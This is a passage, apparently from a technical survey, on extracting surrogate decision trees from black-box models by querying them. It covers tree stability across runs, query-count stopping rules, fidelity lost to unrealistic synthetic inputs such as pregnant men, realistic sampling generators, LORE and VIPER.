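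The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Even checking whether a given tree matches the forest everywhere is NP-hard. With ten features and five thresholds on each, there are 6¹⁰ cells, or about 60 million. Practical cases can be easier. On six data sets with between 7 and 17 features, finding the shallowest exact tree took about 7 seconds on average.

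But the exact trees were often too large to read. The forests had ten trees with at most eight leaves each, yet the smallest single trees that reproduced them exactly averaged 227 leaves, ranging from 12 on one data set to 890 on another. A surrogate with 16 leaves could not have matched most of these forests on every input, however many queries it was trained on.

Much of that size came from regions with no training data. Starting from the shallowest exact trees, which averaged 567 leaves, the experimenters removed every split that had no training rows on one side. This reduced the average to 33 leaves, while average accuracy fell only from 0.804 to 0.803. The smaller trees still match the forest on the training rows but can differ from it elsewhere.

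More recent work builds this compromise into the guarantee. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that shrink an ensemble by removing trees and reweighting the rest while keeping its predictions the same. The original version searches for an input on which the two ensembles disagree, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no such input exists. A 2026 version by Yajima and Matsui requires agreement only in a region chosen to contain a set fraction of the data. Another, by Akkerman and colleagues, also leaves out regions where the original ensemble has low confidence. These methods produce smaller ensembles, not single trees, but a similarly restricted guarantee would make sense for a surrogate tree.

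### How often two runs choose the same tests

A tree can have high fidelity and still look different on each run. If the first run produces a tree that splits first on age and the second produces one that splits first on cholesterol, a doctor who sees only one of the trees may overestimate the importance of its first split.

Bastani and colleagues measured how similar the trees from repeated runs were on the diabetes forest, growing ten trees with their own algorithm and ten with the born-again method. They compared every pair of trees from the same method, position by position, and counted two nodes as matching if they tested the same feature at the same threshold.

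| Inputs, *n* | Path-conditioned sampling | Born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Path-conditioned sampling gave much more repeatable trees, as one would expect, because it provides more inputs for choosing each of the deeper tests. It probably also made more queries in total, since *n* is the number of inputs per node in its algorithm. But with 2,000 inputs per node it still did far better than the born-again method did with 20,000 in total, so the number of queries is unlikely to explain the whole difference unless the tree was large.

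Increasing the number of inputs tenfold, to 20,000 per node, only reduced the disagreement between two runs from 48 to 33 per cent of nodes, although the convergence theorem implies that the trees should eventually stop changing if there are no ties. A likely reason is that some tests are almost equally good, particularly with 384 features to choose from.

The measure can also exaggerate the difference between two trees. Suppose a model predicts high risk for people who are over 50 and have cholesterol above 200. One tree could test age first and another cholesterol first. They would give the same prediction for everyone, yet none of their tests would match by position. A different test at the root can also shift every test below it. It would help to report how often the two trees give the same prediction as well as how many of their nodes match.

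### Querying until the best split is settled

An algorithm can keep querying until a second run would probably choose the same test, instead of fixing the number of queries in advance. Zhou and colleagues do this at every node of their approximation trees. Their algorithm draws an initial batch of inputs, computes the gain of each candidate test, and compares the leading test with each of the others.

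Let *Δ* be the estimated lead in gain over one rival. With many inputs, this estimate varies from sample to sample roughly like a normal variable with variance *σ*²/*n*, where *σ* depends on the two tests and can be estimated from the data. A second run would draw its own sample, so the difference between the two runs' estimates has twice that variance. To have a probability of at most *α* that the second run prefers the rival, the algorithm needs

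$$\Delta > z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > 2\left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the first 1,000 inputs give a lead of 0.004 with *σ* = 0.2. The standard deviation of the difference between runs is then about 0.009, more than twice the lead, and the rival would lead in a second run about a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 13,500 inputs. Halving the lead to 0.002 quadruples the number needed, to about 54,000.

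When there are several rivals, the algorithm adds up the probabilities that each would win in a second run. The sum is an upper limit on the probability that any of them would win, so the algorithm keeps drawing inputs until the sum is below *α*. To keep the list of rivals short, Zhou and colleagues consider only thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the real rows at the node. They also use the black box's class probabilities instead of its final labels, which gives the algorithm more information from each query.

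If two tests are equally good, no sample is large enough to separate them, so the algorithm stops at a cap and takes the current leader. In the example above, confirming a lead of 0.0004 would take about 1.35 million inputs. Some comparisons that need large samples hardly matter. Cutting age at 50 or at 51 may give almost the same gain and almost the same tree, but the algorithm handles that choice the same way as a choice between age and cholesterol.

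The 5 per cent risk also applies to each node separately. A binary tree with 31 nodes has 15 tests, and if each has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing, the probability that all 15 stay the same is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent. Reducing the total risk to 5 per cent means cutting the risk at each test to a third of a percentage point, which takes about 2.7 times as many queries.

Zhou and colleagues found that closely matched candidate tests often made very large samples necessary, and they suspect that many published surrogate trees are unstable for this reason. They argue that how much this matters depends on how the tree is used. If the tree replaces the model, its tests explain its predictions even if they were chosen partly by chance. If the tree is supposed to reveal something about the original model, another run should give the same explanation.

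More queries can remove only the variation that comes from sampling synthetic inputs. If a hospital retrained its forest on a different set of patients, the forest would change, and its surrogate tree could look quite different from the old one, even if each forest's surrogate were perfectly repeatable. Zhou and colleagues address part of this problem with a stopping rule for random forests, whose predictions have a sampling variance that can be estimated. Under the rule, a leaf is not split further once the forest's predictions within it vary no more than retraining would explain, which keeps the tree from copying accidents of the training data. In their experiments, trees of ordinary depth usually stopped well before that point, leaving real structure in the forest undescribed.

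## What goes wrong when the synthetic inputs are unlike real data?

Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a tree can pass a test on thousands of fresh synthetic queries and still disagree with the black-box model on most real cases. A common cause is synthetic inputs that combine feature values that never occur together in real data.

### How impossible inputs arise

If half the patients in a hospital's data are men and an algorithm draws sex and pregnancy independently, half of its synthetic pregnant patients will be men. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses pregnant men to illustrate the problem with shuffling one column while leaving the others in place. Mixing values from different rows can also produce people who finished high school before they were born, or patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic (Mase, Owen and Seiler,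 *Variable importance without impossible data*, 2022). In census data, it can produce a husband who has never married (*Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2019).

Trepan in its published form draws each feature independently, and the Gaussian mixture of Bastani and colleagues does so within each component, so both can generate rows unlike real data, such as one describing a pregnant man. The black-box model still returns a class for such a row, and the algorithm fits the tree to it as it would to any other.

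Suppose the model predicts high risk for pregnant women above a certain age, who make up 80 per cent of pregnant women, and low risk for younger pregnant women and for any input describing a pregnant man. At the node for pregnant patients, path-conditioned sampling draws 1,000 inputs, about 500 of which describe men. The model classes only about 400 of the 1,000 as high risk. If the node becomes a leaf, it is labelled low risk, which disagrees with the model's prediction for 80 per cent of the real patients who reach it.

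If the algorithm splits the node instead, it chooses the wrong test. These are the gains in Gini impurity, assuming that the synthetic men have the same ages as the women:

| Test | Gain on synthetic inputs | Gain on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.32 | 0 |
| Age | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The algorithm splits on sex, which creates a branch for pregnant men that no real patient will ever enter. It then needs another test to separate the women by age. The split on sex is a noticeable waste in a tree limited to 15 tests. A reader would notice a rule about pregnant men, but might not notice one about two blood measurements whose values never occur together.

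Pregnant men make up only 2.5 per cent of the synthetic rows in this example. But if a data set had 20 unrelated pairs of features like this one, the chance that a synthetic row avoided all 20 impossible combinations would be 0.975²⁰, or about 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent or so of rows would describe people who could not exist.

### How far can fidelity fall on real inputs?

Write *R* for the distribution of real inputs and *S* for the sampling distribution. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs *A*:

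$$d(R,S) = \max_A\,|R(A)-S(A)|.$$

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Let *D* be the set of inputs on which the tree and the model disagree. Since *D* is one of the sets that the maximum covers,

$$R(D) \le S(D) + d(R,S).$$

The tree's rate of disagreement with the model on real inputs is at most its rate on synthetic inputs plus the distance between the two input distributions. If the tree disagrees with the model on 5 per cent of synthetic inputs and the distance is 0.3, it could disagree on up to 35 per cent of real ones, which lowers the guaranteed fidelity from 95 to 65 per cent.

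The surrogate would reach that limit only if its disagreements with the black box lay wherever real inputs are more common than synthetic ones. That would be unlikely by chance, but the tree-growing algorithm makes it more likely. It reduces errors where it has many synthetic inputs, so the remaining errors tend to collect where it has few, including any real cases that the sampler misses.

The distance for the whole data set can also hide a much larger one inside a node. For yes/no features, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares:

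| | Real share | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women | 5% | 2.5% |
| Pregnant men | 0% | 2.5% |
| Other women | 45% | 47.5% |
| Other men | 50% | 47.5% |

The four differences add up to 10 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.05. Among pregnant patients alone, the real rows are all women and the synthetic ones are half men, so the distance is 0.5. At that node the bound allows almost any rate of disagreement. The leaf in the earlier example disagrees with the model on 40 per cent of synthetic inputs and 80 per cent of real ones, close to the bound of 90 per cent.

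With 20 unrelated pairs, the distance over the whole data set is at least 0.4, because 40 per cent of synthetic rows contain a combination that never occurs in real rows. An exact relationship between numerical features can increase the distance even more. If the data include height, weight and body mass index, every real row satisfies the formula that connects them, but independent draws almost never do, so the distance is 1 and the bound places no limit on disagreement.

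The tree may still work well when the synthetic inputs are unlike real data. A test such as "body mass index above 30" doesn't depend on whether the inputs satisfy the body mass index formula exactly, so the bound on the tree's error can be far too pessimistic. The bound is also hard to compute because it requires knowing the real distribution, and if that were known, the inputs could be sampled from it directly. The bound is mainly useful for showing how badly a tree that scores well on synthetic inputs could do on real data.

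The same problem arises when models are trained on synthetic data for purposes other than explanation. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained models on images from several current generators and concluded that a complete lack of overlap between real and synthetic data is a practical concern, so such models need rigorous validation against real data. In a simpler experiment where the two did overlap, small networks trained on synthetic data varied more from run to run when there were few samples. The paper therefore recommends using more synthetic samples than one would use real ones. Extra samples can't help in regions that the sampler never reaches.

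### Trees trained without any real data

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, tested an extreme case, in which the person building the surrogate has the network but none of its data, perhaps because the data are confidential. They trained networks on eight real data sets, mostly medical and financial. For each network, they generated 10,000 synthetic inputs, labelled them with the network's outputs and grew a tree with CART.

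The experiment compared three ways of generating the inputs. One drew every feature from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and another drew every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The third picked a distribution family at random for each feature (uniform, normal, gamma, beta or Poisson) and gave it random parameters. The table shows percentage fidelity on held-out real rows, averaged over ten trials. The last column is for a rival method that predicts a tree directly from the network's weights.

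| Data set | Mixed families | Uniform | Normal | Predicted from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 71.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 95.5 |
| Medical insurance | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 82.7 |
| Breast cancer (original) | 83.6 | 39.4 | 31.9 | 97.1 |
| Breast cancer (diagnostic) | 56.4 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 80.4 |
| Heart disease | 74.7 | 85.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 |
| Cervical cancer | 65.4 | 71.9 | 60.8 | 84.7 |
| House loans | 77.1 | 96.9 | 59.8 | 100.0 |
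| Credit card default | 69.2 | 74.8 | 34.3 | 75.8 |
| **Mean** | **73.2** | **72.8** | **59.7** | **86.2** |

Several of these trees matched the network less often than random guessing would have. On the original breast cancer data, trees trained on inputs drawn from a normal distribution matched it on 31.9 per cent of patients. Generating more than 10,000 inputs did not improve fidelity, which suggests that the inputs were in the wrong places rather than too few.

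The normal scheme probably did so badly because its values were on the wrong scale. Marton and colleagues assume that features run from 0 to 1, as is common for neural networks, but a standard normal value falls in that range only 34 per cent of the time. With nine features, about 1 synthetic row in 16,000 has every value in range, so a batch of 10,000 may contain none.

In a two-dimensional experiment, most of the real data lay in a small corner of a square input space, where part of the network's decision boundary separated the two classes. Trees trained on synthetic inputs reproduced the boundary across a large, nearly empty area but missed the part in that corner. Their fidelity on real data was at most 36.2 per cent, although plots of their predictions looked much like the network's. A tree trained on the real data reproduced the boundary in the corner correctly.

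#### A tree with 82.7 per cent fidelity, or 25.3

The credit card data cover 30,000 clients in Taiwan, and the network predicts whether each will default on the next payment. Marton and colleagues examined one tree from the mixed scheme and found that its fidelity was 82.7 per cent on its synthetic inputs but 25.3 per cent on real data. By the bound above, the synthetic and real distributions must be at least 0.574 apart.

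The tree first tested whether an earlier payment exceeded 373,000, and it predicted no default for everyone above that amount. Only 6 of the 30,000 real clients were above it, and all 6 ended in the same leaf, so the further tests on that side did not separate any real clients. On the other side, 29,928 clients reached a single leaf that predicted default. Somebody without the real data would see only the score of 82.7 per cent and might conclude that the network ignores the payment history of anyone who has once made a large payment.

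This tree was a single draw, and its scheme averaged 69.2 per cent fidelity on the same data. The tree predicted default for all but 7 clients and matched the network's predictions a quarter of the time, so the network must have predicted no default for roughly 75 per cent of clients. A tree that always predicted no default would therefore have had a fidelity of about 75 per cent. This makes the weight-based tree's 75.8 per cent less impressive than the comparison suggests. The uniform scheme averaged 74.8 per cent.

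#### How the weight-based method works

The rival method explains a network without querying it. Marton and colleagues generate many artificial data sets and train a network on each. They then train another network, the I-Net (Interpretation Net), to turn the weights of any one of these networks into a tree. The I-Net outputs the feature and threshold for each test and a class probability for each leaf. Its training loss measures how far the tree's probabilities are from the classes that the original network assigns to its own training data.

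That last detail probably explains why the method works. A network's weights contain some information about where its training data lay, and the I-Net can learn to use it to identify which parts of the decision boundary matter. Given a new network, it needs only the weights. On the credit data, its tree first tested whether the client's previous payment was at least three months late, which is a much more plausible reason to predict default.

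This method needs the model's weights, so an auditor who can only send queries can't use it. It also did worse than simple sampling on two of the eight data sets, by 12 points on heart disease and 8 on medical insurance.

The sampling schemes were also crude, since none used any knowledge of the real data and all drew their inputs before CART began. Trepan and the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues fit their distributions to real rows and add inputs at each node, so these results are weak evidence of how often those algorithms fail. Marton and colleagues also don't report any trees trained on the real rows of the eight data sets, so one can't tell how much of the missing fidelity was due to unrealistic inputs and how much to the limited size of the trees.

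They argue that unrealistic inputs do most harm to simple surrogates. A large tree can match the model both where real data is plentiful and where there is none. A small tree can't match it everywhere, and the sampling distribution determines which parts it misses. Their results with soft decision trees, which use a weighted combination of all the features in each test, partly support this. These more complex trees raised average fidelity from 72.8 to 82.8 per cent with uniform inputs and from 73.2 to 76.1 per cent with the mixed scheme, but lowered it from 59.7 to 51.3 per cent with normally distributed inputs.

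### How models behave where they have no data

A black-box model's output for an impossible input depends on how its learning method extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch studied this by training random forests on 200 rows with two features that had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome depended only on the first feature, apart from a little noise.

Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended only on the first feature, as they should. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both. Each tree predicts the average training outcome in the leaf that an input reaches, and a leaf that covers an empty corner has to extend far enough to include some real rows. In some trees it extends towards rows where both features are high, and in others towards rows where both are low.

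Synthetic inputs that are unlike real data could easily mislead somebody reading a surrogate tree. For example, the black-box model may be a random forest trained on data in which two features are positively correlated. At a node for inputs with a high first feature, a sampler that ignores the correlation draws many inputs with a low second feature. The forest's output drops for these inputs, so the tree tests the second feature, even though that feature has no effect on the outcome and the forest hardly uses it for real inputs.

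Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data of the same kind and found that predictions varied much more between networks away from the data. A surrogate tree that relies on those regions could therefore change considerably if someone retrained the network, even if the network's predictions for real inputs stayed almost the same. The title of the 2021 journal version, which adds Zhou as a third author, still includes the conclusion that unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation.

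More recent evidence shows that the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained three models to predict house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They shuffled one feature at a time and measured its importance by how much the error rose, then repeated this with shuffles that kept each feature consistent with the others. In a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, the share of land zoned for large lots had an importance of about 220 with free shuffling and 0.72 with restricted shuffling.

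Borgonovo and colleagues examined the artificial inputs behind another explanation method and found that the same regression valued one house at about −1,000, although the average price on that scale was 22.5. The regression was the most accurate of the three models on held-out data, with an *R*² of 0.92, so good accuracy on real inputs doesn't guarantee reasonable predictions on synthetic ones. Extrapolation also inflated some importance scores for a neural network, but it had much less effect on a random forest, whose predictions are averages of training outcomes and so can't fall outside their range.

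Extreme outputs are especially damaging when the surrogate predicts numbers, because such trees usually choose splits that reduce squared error. Real house prices in this data set have a variance of 84. If 1 per cent of synthetic houses received a prediction of −1,000, the variance would rise above 10,000, and the algorithm would use its first splits to separate those houses from the rest. Extreme outputs affect a tree that predicts classes less, since −1,000 and a slightly low price both count as "low".

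When many features are related, a sampler can miss the real data completely. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) created a data set with 20 features that were all close to 0 or all close to 1 in normal rows. In the 1 per cent of rows that were outliers, the first five features had the opposite value from the rest. An isolation forest model identified the outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues then used inputs spliced together from different rows to explain the model's predictions with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

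The explanations named the wrong features in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level tested, because splicing had turned normal rows into outliers. Explanations based on realistic inputs had a far lower error rate. A surrogate tree trained on independent draws would have the same problem. Only about 1 draw in 524,000 would have all 20 features on the same side, as normal rows do, so a thousand queries at the root would almost certainly include no normal row.

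A model can also behave differently on queries that are recognisably synthetic. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) found that changing a model's behaviour only in regions with little data can significantly alter an explanation.

### Could boundary sampling make this worse?

A model's decision boundary can extend into regions with no real data, so queries that follow it can be unrealistic. For example, the earlier model predicts high risk when two features between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1. If the features in real data are always within 0.1 of each other, real inputs lie in a narrow band along one diagonal of the square of possible inputs, while the boundary runs along the other diagonal. Queries spread evenly along the boundary would fall outside this band 90 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for queries spread evenly over the whole square.

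Those percentages may understate the effect on the tree. If real inputs are spread evenly over the band, the single test "first feature above 0.5" matches the model on about 97 per cent of them, but on only 75 per cent of the whole square. Boundary queries would tend to make the algorithm build a staircase of tests along the full diagonal. Most of its steps would be in corners with no real inputs.

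*Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) points out that if a surrogate of any kind is too simple to follow the twists of the original model's decision boundary, queries that explore those twists may be irrelevant. Small trees are often too simple to follow them.

ALBA and ALPA limit the risk of unrealistic inputs by starting from real rows, but ALPA can still produce them. For example, a point halfway between the rows for a pregnant woman and a man would be half male and half pregnant.

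The available evidence is indirect. Arzamasov and colleagues found lower accuracy with ALPA's inputs, but unrealistic inputs are only one possible reason. A direct test would grow some trees from boundary queries and others from the same number of path-conditioned queries, then compare their fidelity on real rows as the features became more strongly related.

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) measured the fidelity of surrogates trained partly on counterfactuals close to the boundary, but these surrogates were neural networks rather than trees. On a credit data set, ordinary training shifted the surrogate's boundary, so the surrogate gave favourable predictions to too many applicants whom the original model rejected. A loss function designed for points near the boundary reduced the shift. This confirms that boundary queries can distort a surrogate, but they can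 do so even when every query is realistic. The claim that boundary sampling makes unrealistic inputs more harmful to trees therefore depends mainly on reasoning like the example above.

### Does behaviour on unrealistic inputs need explaining?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should cover unrealistic inputs. Marton and colleagues are less interested in how a model treats data points that do not occur in reality, and want a surrogate to match the model where most samples lie. Mase and colleagues go further and argue that users cannot trust an explanation of a decision if it relies on impossible inputs. Frye and colleagues add that two models with identical outputs on all real data should get the same explanation, but the explanations may differ if they also depend on the models' outputs on unrealistic inputs.

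The opposing argument is that unrealistic inputs can show which features a model uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. An explanation that preserved the correlations in the data gave some credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, while one that broke the correlations gave it none.

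If a black box uses waist circumference, a surrogate tree grown only on real rows could mistakenly test body mass index instead and lose little fidelity, because the two are correlated. If the algorithm drew the features independently, a test on body mass index would gain nothing, and the tree would use waist circumference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that whether an explanation should break or respect correlations between features depends on its purpose. In a lending example, they let applicants change the features that each explanation ranked highest. Following the explanation that broke correlations reduced the predicted risk of default far more, because it pointed to features the model used. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the explanation that respected correlations found more of the right genes. Chen and colleagues think being true to the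 model is best for most explanations of AI systems.

But their lending model was a logistic regression, whose log-odds respond to each feature in the same way everywhere. The forests that Hooker and Mentch studied began to depend on an irrelevant feature when given inputs unlike their training data. For a model like that, breaking a correlation between features can make the wrong one look important. Unrealistic queries are therefore most informative about models that extrapolate smoothly, but someone with only query access may not know whether the model does.

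Inputs that are rare today may also become common, for example if a hospital starts using its model on younger patients or a bank enters a new market. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) measured how much fidelity several explanation methods lost when the data shifted. LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) lost 13 to 19 per cent, but held up somewhat better than MUSE, which does not perturb its inputs. The paper attributes the difference to the perturbed inputs. This suggests that some sampling beyond the current data helps an explanation stay faithful when the data shifts, although the gain was modest and these surrogates were not trees grown with queries.

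Auditors have another reason to look beyond typical inputs. If a model treats 1 per cent of patients dangerously, a surrogate can miss the problem and lose only one percentage point of fidelity. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2021) used Trepan to build surrogates with more than 90 per cent fidelity, then counted how many of their paths different test inputs followed. Synthetic inputs covered about 51 per cent more paths than held-out rows did, and exposed robustness failures on about 45 per cent more paths. A test set of real rows can therefore leave much of a tree unchecked, though some of the extra paths may be impossible for a real person to follow.

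In practice, rare inputs are hard to distinguish from impossible ones. Mase and colleagues note that no method can reliably determine where a distribution ends. A very young defendant with a very long arrest record is extremely unlikely, but a court could see one, and the model's prediction would then matter a great deal to that defendant. Recording errors can also put impossible combinations into real data, as when a clerk ticks the wrong box and a hospital's records list a man as pregnant.

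## How can queries be kept realistic, and how can errors be caught?

Generators that draw each feature separately are a common source of impossible inputs. One remedy is to make small changes to whole real rows instead. Arzamasov and colleagues compared twelve generators, including several of each kind, in their PRELIM framework. PRELIM trains a black box, either a random forest or boosted trees, on 100 or 400 real rows and usually adds synthetic rows to reach a total of 100,000. The black box labels the synthetic rows, and CART grows a tree on all the rows. The experiment covered 30 data sets, with 25 random splits of each, and measured accuracy and fidelity. The comparison tree was grown on the real rows alone, with either at most eight leaves or a number of leaves set by cross-validation.

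Four generators improved both measures on average without making the trees much larger, and all four start from whole rows.

| Generator | How it makes a new input |
|---|---|
| KDE | adds Gaussian noise to every feature of a real row |
| KDEB | picks a random point in a ball around a real row |
| MUNGE | changes about half of a row's features, by more if its nearest neighbour is far away |
| SMOTE | picks values between those of a row and one of its five nearest neighbours |

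With 400 real rows, six other generators tended to make small trees less accurate than the comparison tree. Three of them draw each feature separately, and one of those uses the same kind of estimate as Trepan. The other three are a generator that uniformly fills the boxes defined by a forest's rules, ALPA's boundary sampler, and ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE that favours isolated rows in this experiment.

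Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9. With 400 rows, the KDE bandwidth rule that Arzamasov and colleagues use adds noise of about 0.27 standard deviations to each feature, which lowers the correlation to 0.84. Drawing each feature independently would lower it to 0.

Eight-leaf trees trained with KDE were more accurate than the comparison trees in 70 to 77 per cent of runs. On average, KDE closed between 17 and 41 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the ordinary tree and the black box. Some of this gain may come from the black box's labels, since the comparison tree learned from true labels. This difference doesn't affect the ranking of the generators, because the same black box labelled all their inputs. However, the ranking doesn't show whether Trepan itself works badly, because PRELIM draws all its inputs before growing the tree. It therefore tests Trepan's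 sampling distribution without the extra inputs that Trepan adds at each node.

Arzamasov and colleagues also set aside real rows, removed their labels and had the black box label them again. The resulting trees tended to be more accurate than those trained with KDE, even though there were fewer than 10,000 of these real rows and nearly 100,000 synthetic ones. Anyone who has unlabelled real inputs should therefore query the model on those first.

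The experiment left out categorical features and any feature with fewer than 20 distinct values, so it provides little evidence about impossible combinations such as pregnant men. KDE also breaks exact formulas. If it adds separate noise to height, weight and body mass index, the index no longer matches the height and weight, so it would be better to compute the index from the noisy height and weight. Written rules can catch other impossible inputs. State and colleagues let users express background knowledge as linear constraints when asking questions about a finished tree. A sampler could use similar constraints, such as "diastolic pressure is below systolic", to reject inputs before querying the model. This takes almost no computation, but it catches only the impossible inputs that someone has written a rule for.

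### Neighbours of a single case

A tree that explains only one decision needs realistic inputs only around one real case. LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced, makes them with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 500 copies of the case and goes through ten rounds of selection. In each round it keeps the fittest candidates, swaps feature values between some of them, and replaces some values with random ones. The fitness of a candidate *z* for a case *x* is

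$$\text{fitness}(z) = \mathbf{1}[b(z)=b(x)] + \big(1-d(x,z)\big) - \mathbf{1}[z=x],$$

where *b* is the black box and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. A candidate at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9 if it gets the same class as the case and 0.9 if it doesn't, while an exact copy scores 1. A second run rewards candidates that get the other class, so the final 1,000 inputs should include plenty from both sides of the decision boundary. Ten rounds with 1,000 candidates make about 10,000 queries for one explanation.

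LORE then grows a C4.5 tree on these inputs. The path the case follows gives the reason for the decision, and the paths to the other class that require the fewest changes show how to reverse it. In one of the paper's examples, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 can't get a loan because the tree denies loans to clerks aged 25 or under with incomes up to 900. One way to reverse the decision is to earn more than 900.

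LORE's trees had a fidelity, measured as F1, of 0.992 on data about criminal defendants and 0.988 on German credit data. But Guidotti and colleagues measured this on the generated neighbours that had trained the trees. On the real case that each tree was meant to explain, the tree gave the same class as the black box only 94.2 per cent of the time on the first data set and 92.5 per cent on the second. A single tree grown from all the test cases agreed less often, 90.2 and 88.0 per cent of the time, and was deeper. One query is enough to detect a mismatch between a local tree and the black box on the case being explained, and the user can then grow another tree.

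A synthetic input can be close to a real case and still be impossible. LORE draws each replacement value from that feature's own distribution, and its distance function measures how much the input has changed, regardless of whether the result makes sense. Turning a pregnant woman into a pregnant man changes one feature, so the result counts as a close neighbour. A later version, LORE_sa, generates several neighbourhoods for the same case, grows a tree on each and merges the trees. This should make the explanation less dependent on one random draw, but it doesn't remove impossible neighbours. The current software, *LORE sa*, can use plain random sampling instead of the genetic algorithm.

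Some newer methods make the neighbours more realistic. One is MeLIME, a variant of LIME that uses the data to choose its neighbourhoods. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, say its drawback is that setting it up takes domain knowledge. Their own method perturbs the case at random, grows an ordinary tree, and then replaces its sharp thresholds with gradual ones that gradient descent can adjust. They report higher fidelity than with the usual surrogates but, like *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measure it on perturbed inputs. A high score on such inputs shows that a surrogate copies the model near the case, including on inputs that no real person could have. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do use real rows for a separate measure of whether similar cases get similar explanations.

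### Letting the tree control the system

If the black box controls something, running the system produces realistic inputs. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, trains trees to imitate control policies. As the earlier pole-balancing results suggest, one wrong action can lead to states that a tree's training data never covered. VIPER finds those states by letting the tree make its own mistakes:

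1. Run the original policy several times, recording each state and the policy's action there.
2. Draw states from this collection, favouring those where a wrong action is costly, and grow a CART tree on them.
3. Let the tree control the system, and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the original policy for the action it would have taken in each of those states, and add them to the collection.
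5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the best tree.

The weight of a state *s* in step 2 is

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here *Q(s, a)* is the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the original policy afterwards, and *V(s)* is the total from following the policy throughout. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. VIPER needs these values as well as the policy's actions. If the policy outputs a probability for each action, VIPER can use the logarithms of those probabilities as a substitute.

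Suppose the pole is nearly upright in 95 per cent of states, where the worst action loses 1 unit of reward, and about to fall in the other 5 per cent, where the worst action loses 95. After weighting, the dangerous states make up 83 per cent of the tree's training data. These weights deliberately depart from the frequencies of real inputs to produce a tree that performs well, unlike the weights that correct for boundary queries, which restore those frequencies.

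Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show that a tree with higher fidelity to a policy can collect less reward. The best policy walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A tree that always goes left matches this policy everywhere except at the turn, but receives no reward. A tree that always goes right finds a reward nearly as large at the other end, even though it disagrees with the policy almost everywhere.

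A test of the weighting on the video game Pong compared VIPER with DAGGER, an older algorithm that collects states in the same way but doesn't weight them by how much a wrong move would lower the score. Scores run from −21 to 21, and the table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
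| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both algorithms let the tree visit its own states, so this comparison measures the benefit of the weights, not of collecting inputs from actual use. The tree size needed for other tasks varied widely. A tree with a single test kept a pole upright on a moving cart, while the tree controlling a simulated running animal needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the original network's 4,189.

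VIPER's trees also allowed a stricter check than a fidelity score. In a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall, a 31-node tree earned a perfect score. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to search every permitted starting state for one from which the tree could lose, and found one near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't lose from that state, so the tree had introduced the error. They repaired the tree by adding a test at the top, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof required an exact description of how the ball and paddle move, and no equally exact description exists of how hospital patients' conditions change.

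Later work has qualified and extended these 2018 results. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people can look up which rules led to an action in a large VIPER tree but can't work through the tree themselves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that smaller trees could perform as well as VIPER's. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents acting at once.

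Most surrogate trees explain classifiers, whose outputs usually don't affect which input comes next. For these classifiers, a log of the inputs received in use is the equivalent of VIPER's third step. When decisions do affect later inputs, as in medical treatment, letting an unfinished tree make the decisions would be dangerous outside a simulation.

### The cost of staying close to the data

Queries that stay close to real rows add little where real rows are scarce, which is where the tree-growing algorithm wanted more inputs. The standard formula for clustered samples shows how little. If a sampler makes *n* inputs from *k* real rows in a leaf, then for estimating the leaf's class shares they are worth about

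$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\left(\frac{n}{k}-1\right)\rho}$$

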